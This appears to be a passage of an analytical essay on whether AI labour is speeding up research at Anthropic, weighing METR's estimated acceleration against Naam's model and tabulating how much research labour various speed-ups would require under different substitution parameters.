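In the long run, a loop of Naam's strength would make progress 11% to 25% faster. The low end of METR's judgement fits this, but its main judgement, a 67% gain from AI, does not. Naam argued in September that there were no signs of acceleration. METR's later result weakens that claim for Anthropic, largely because of models that outsiders couldn't have known about. As thezvi observes, the public models alone could still be explained by progress that jumped once, with Claude Mythos, and otherwise kept its old rate.

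METR's result doesn't refute Naam's main conclusion, since in both estimates the feedback is too weak to sustain itself. Naam admits that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI and that he could be making the same mistake.

### What the measurements can show about compute

Before its assessment, METR had thought a marked acceleration would be surprising, because diminishing returns and dependence on compute meant that some other input would probably have to grow remarkably fast to produce one. The pace doubled anyway, without faster growth in training compute. This is evidence against the claim that training compute alone sets the speed of progress.

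The evidence about experiments is much weaker, because METR's statement about the cause of the acceleration covers training compute, which can grow at a different rate from experiment compute. If labour and experiment compute have equal weight and sigma is 1, doubling research speed takes either four times as much labour or four times as much experiment compute, on top of its usual growth. METR attributes most of the acceleration to AI, but the public can't see how it ruled out the alternative.

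METR looked for bottlenecks and saw no evidence that limits on algorithms, training compute, experiment compute or data would prevent further progress over the next twelve months. However, its view of the bottlenecks changed several times as it received more detailed information, and it is not confident in the result. The finding also does not apply to a software intelligence explosion on fixed hardware, because METR did not assume that Anthropic's supply of chips would stop growing.

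A speed-up of about two times is also too small to reveal most of the proposed ceilings. The table shows how much research labour a company would need to reach different speeds with fixed experiment compute and equal weights.

| Research speed | Labour needed if sigma is 1 | If sigma is 0.83 | If sigma is 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 4 times | 4.5 times | 5.4 times |
| 4 times | 16 times | 27 times | about 200 times |
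| 10 times | 100 times | 810 times | Impossible |

When research runs at twice the speed, the three cases are too similar for any existing measure of AI labour to distinguish them. If AI multiplied research labour by twelve, as the staff polls suggest, but only doubled research speed, sigma would be about 0.55 and no amount of labour could raise the speed more than about 2.3-fold. If staff overstated their gains by a factor of three, the true increase in labour would be fourfold, which fits a sigma of 1 and no ceiling on speed.

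A fourfold speed-up would be far more informative if someone also measured how much AI labour and experiment compute had grown. Cunningham and colleagues want AI companies to publish such figures, along with the share of technical advances that AI produces. McCandlish has promised a report with Anthropic's analysis of its own pace of progress.
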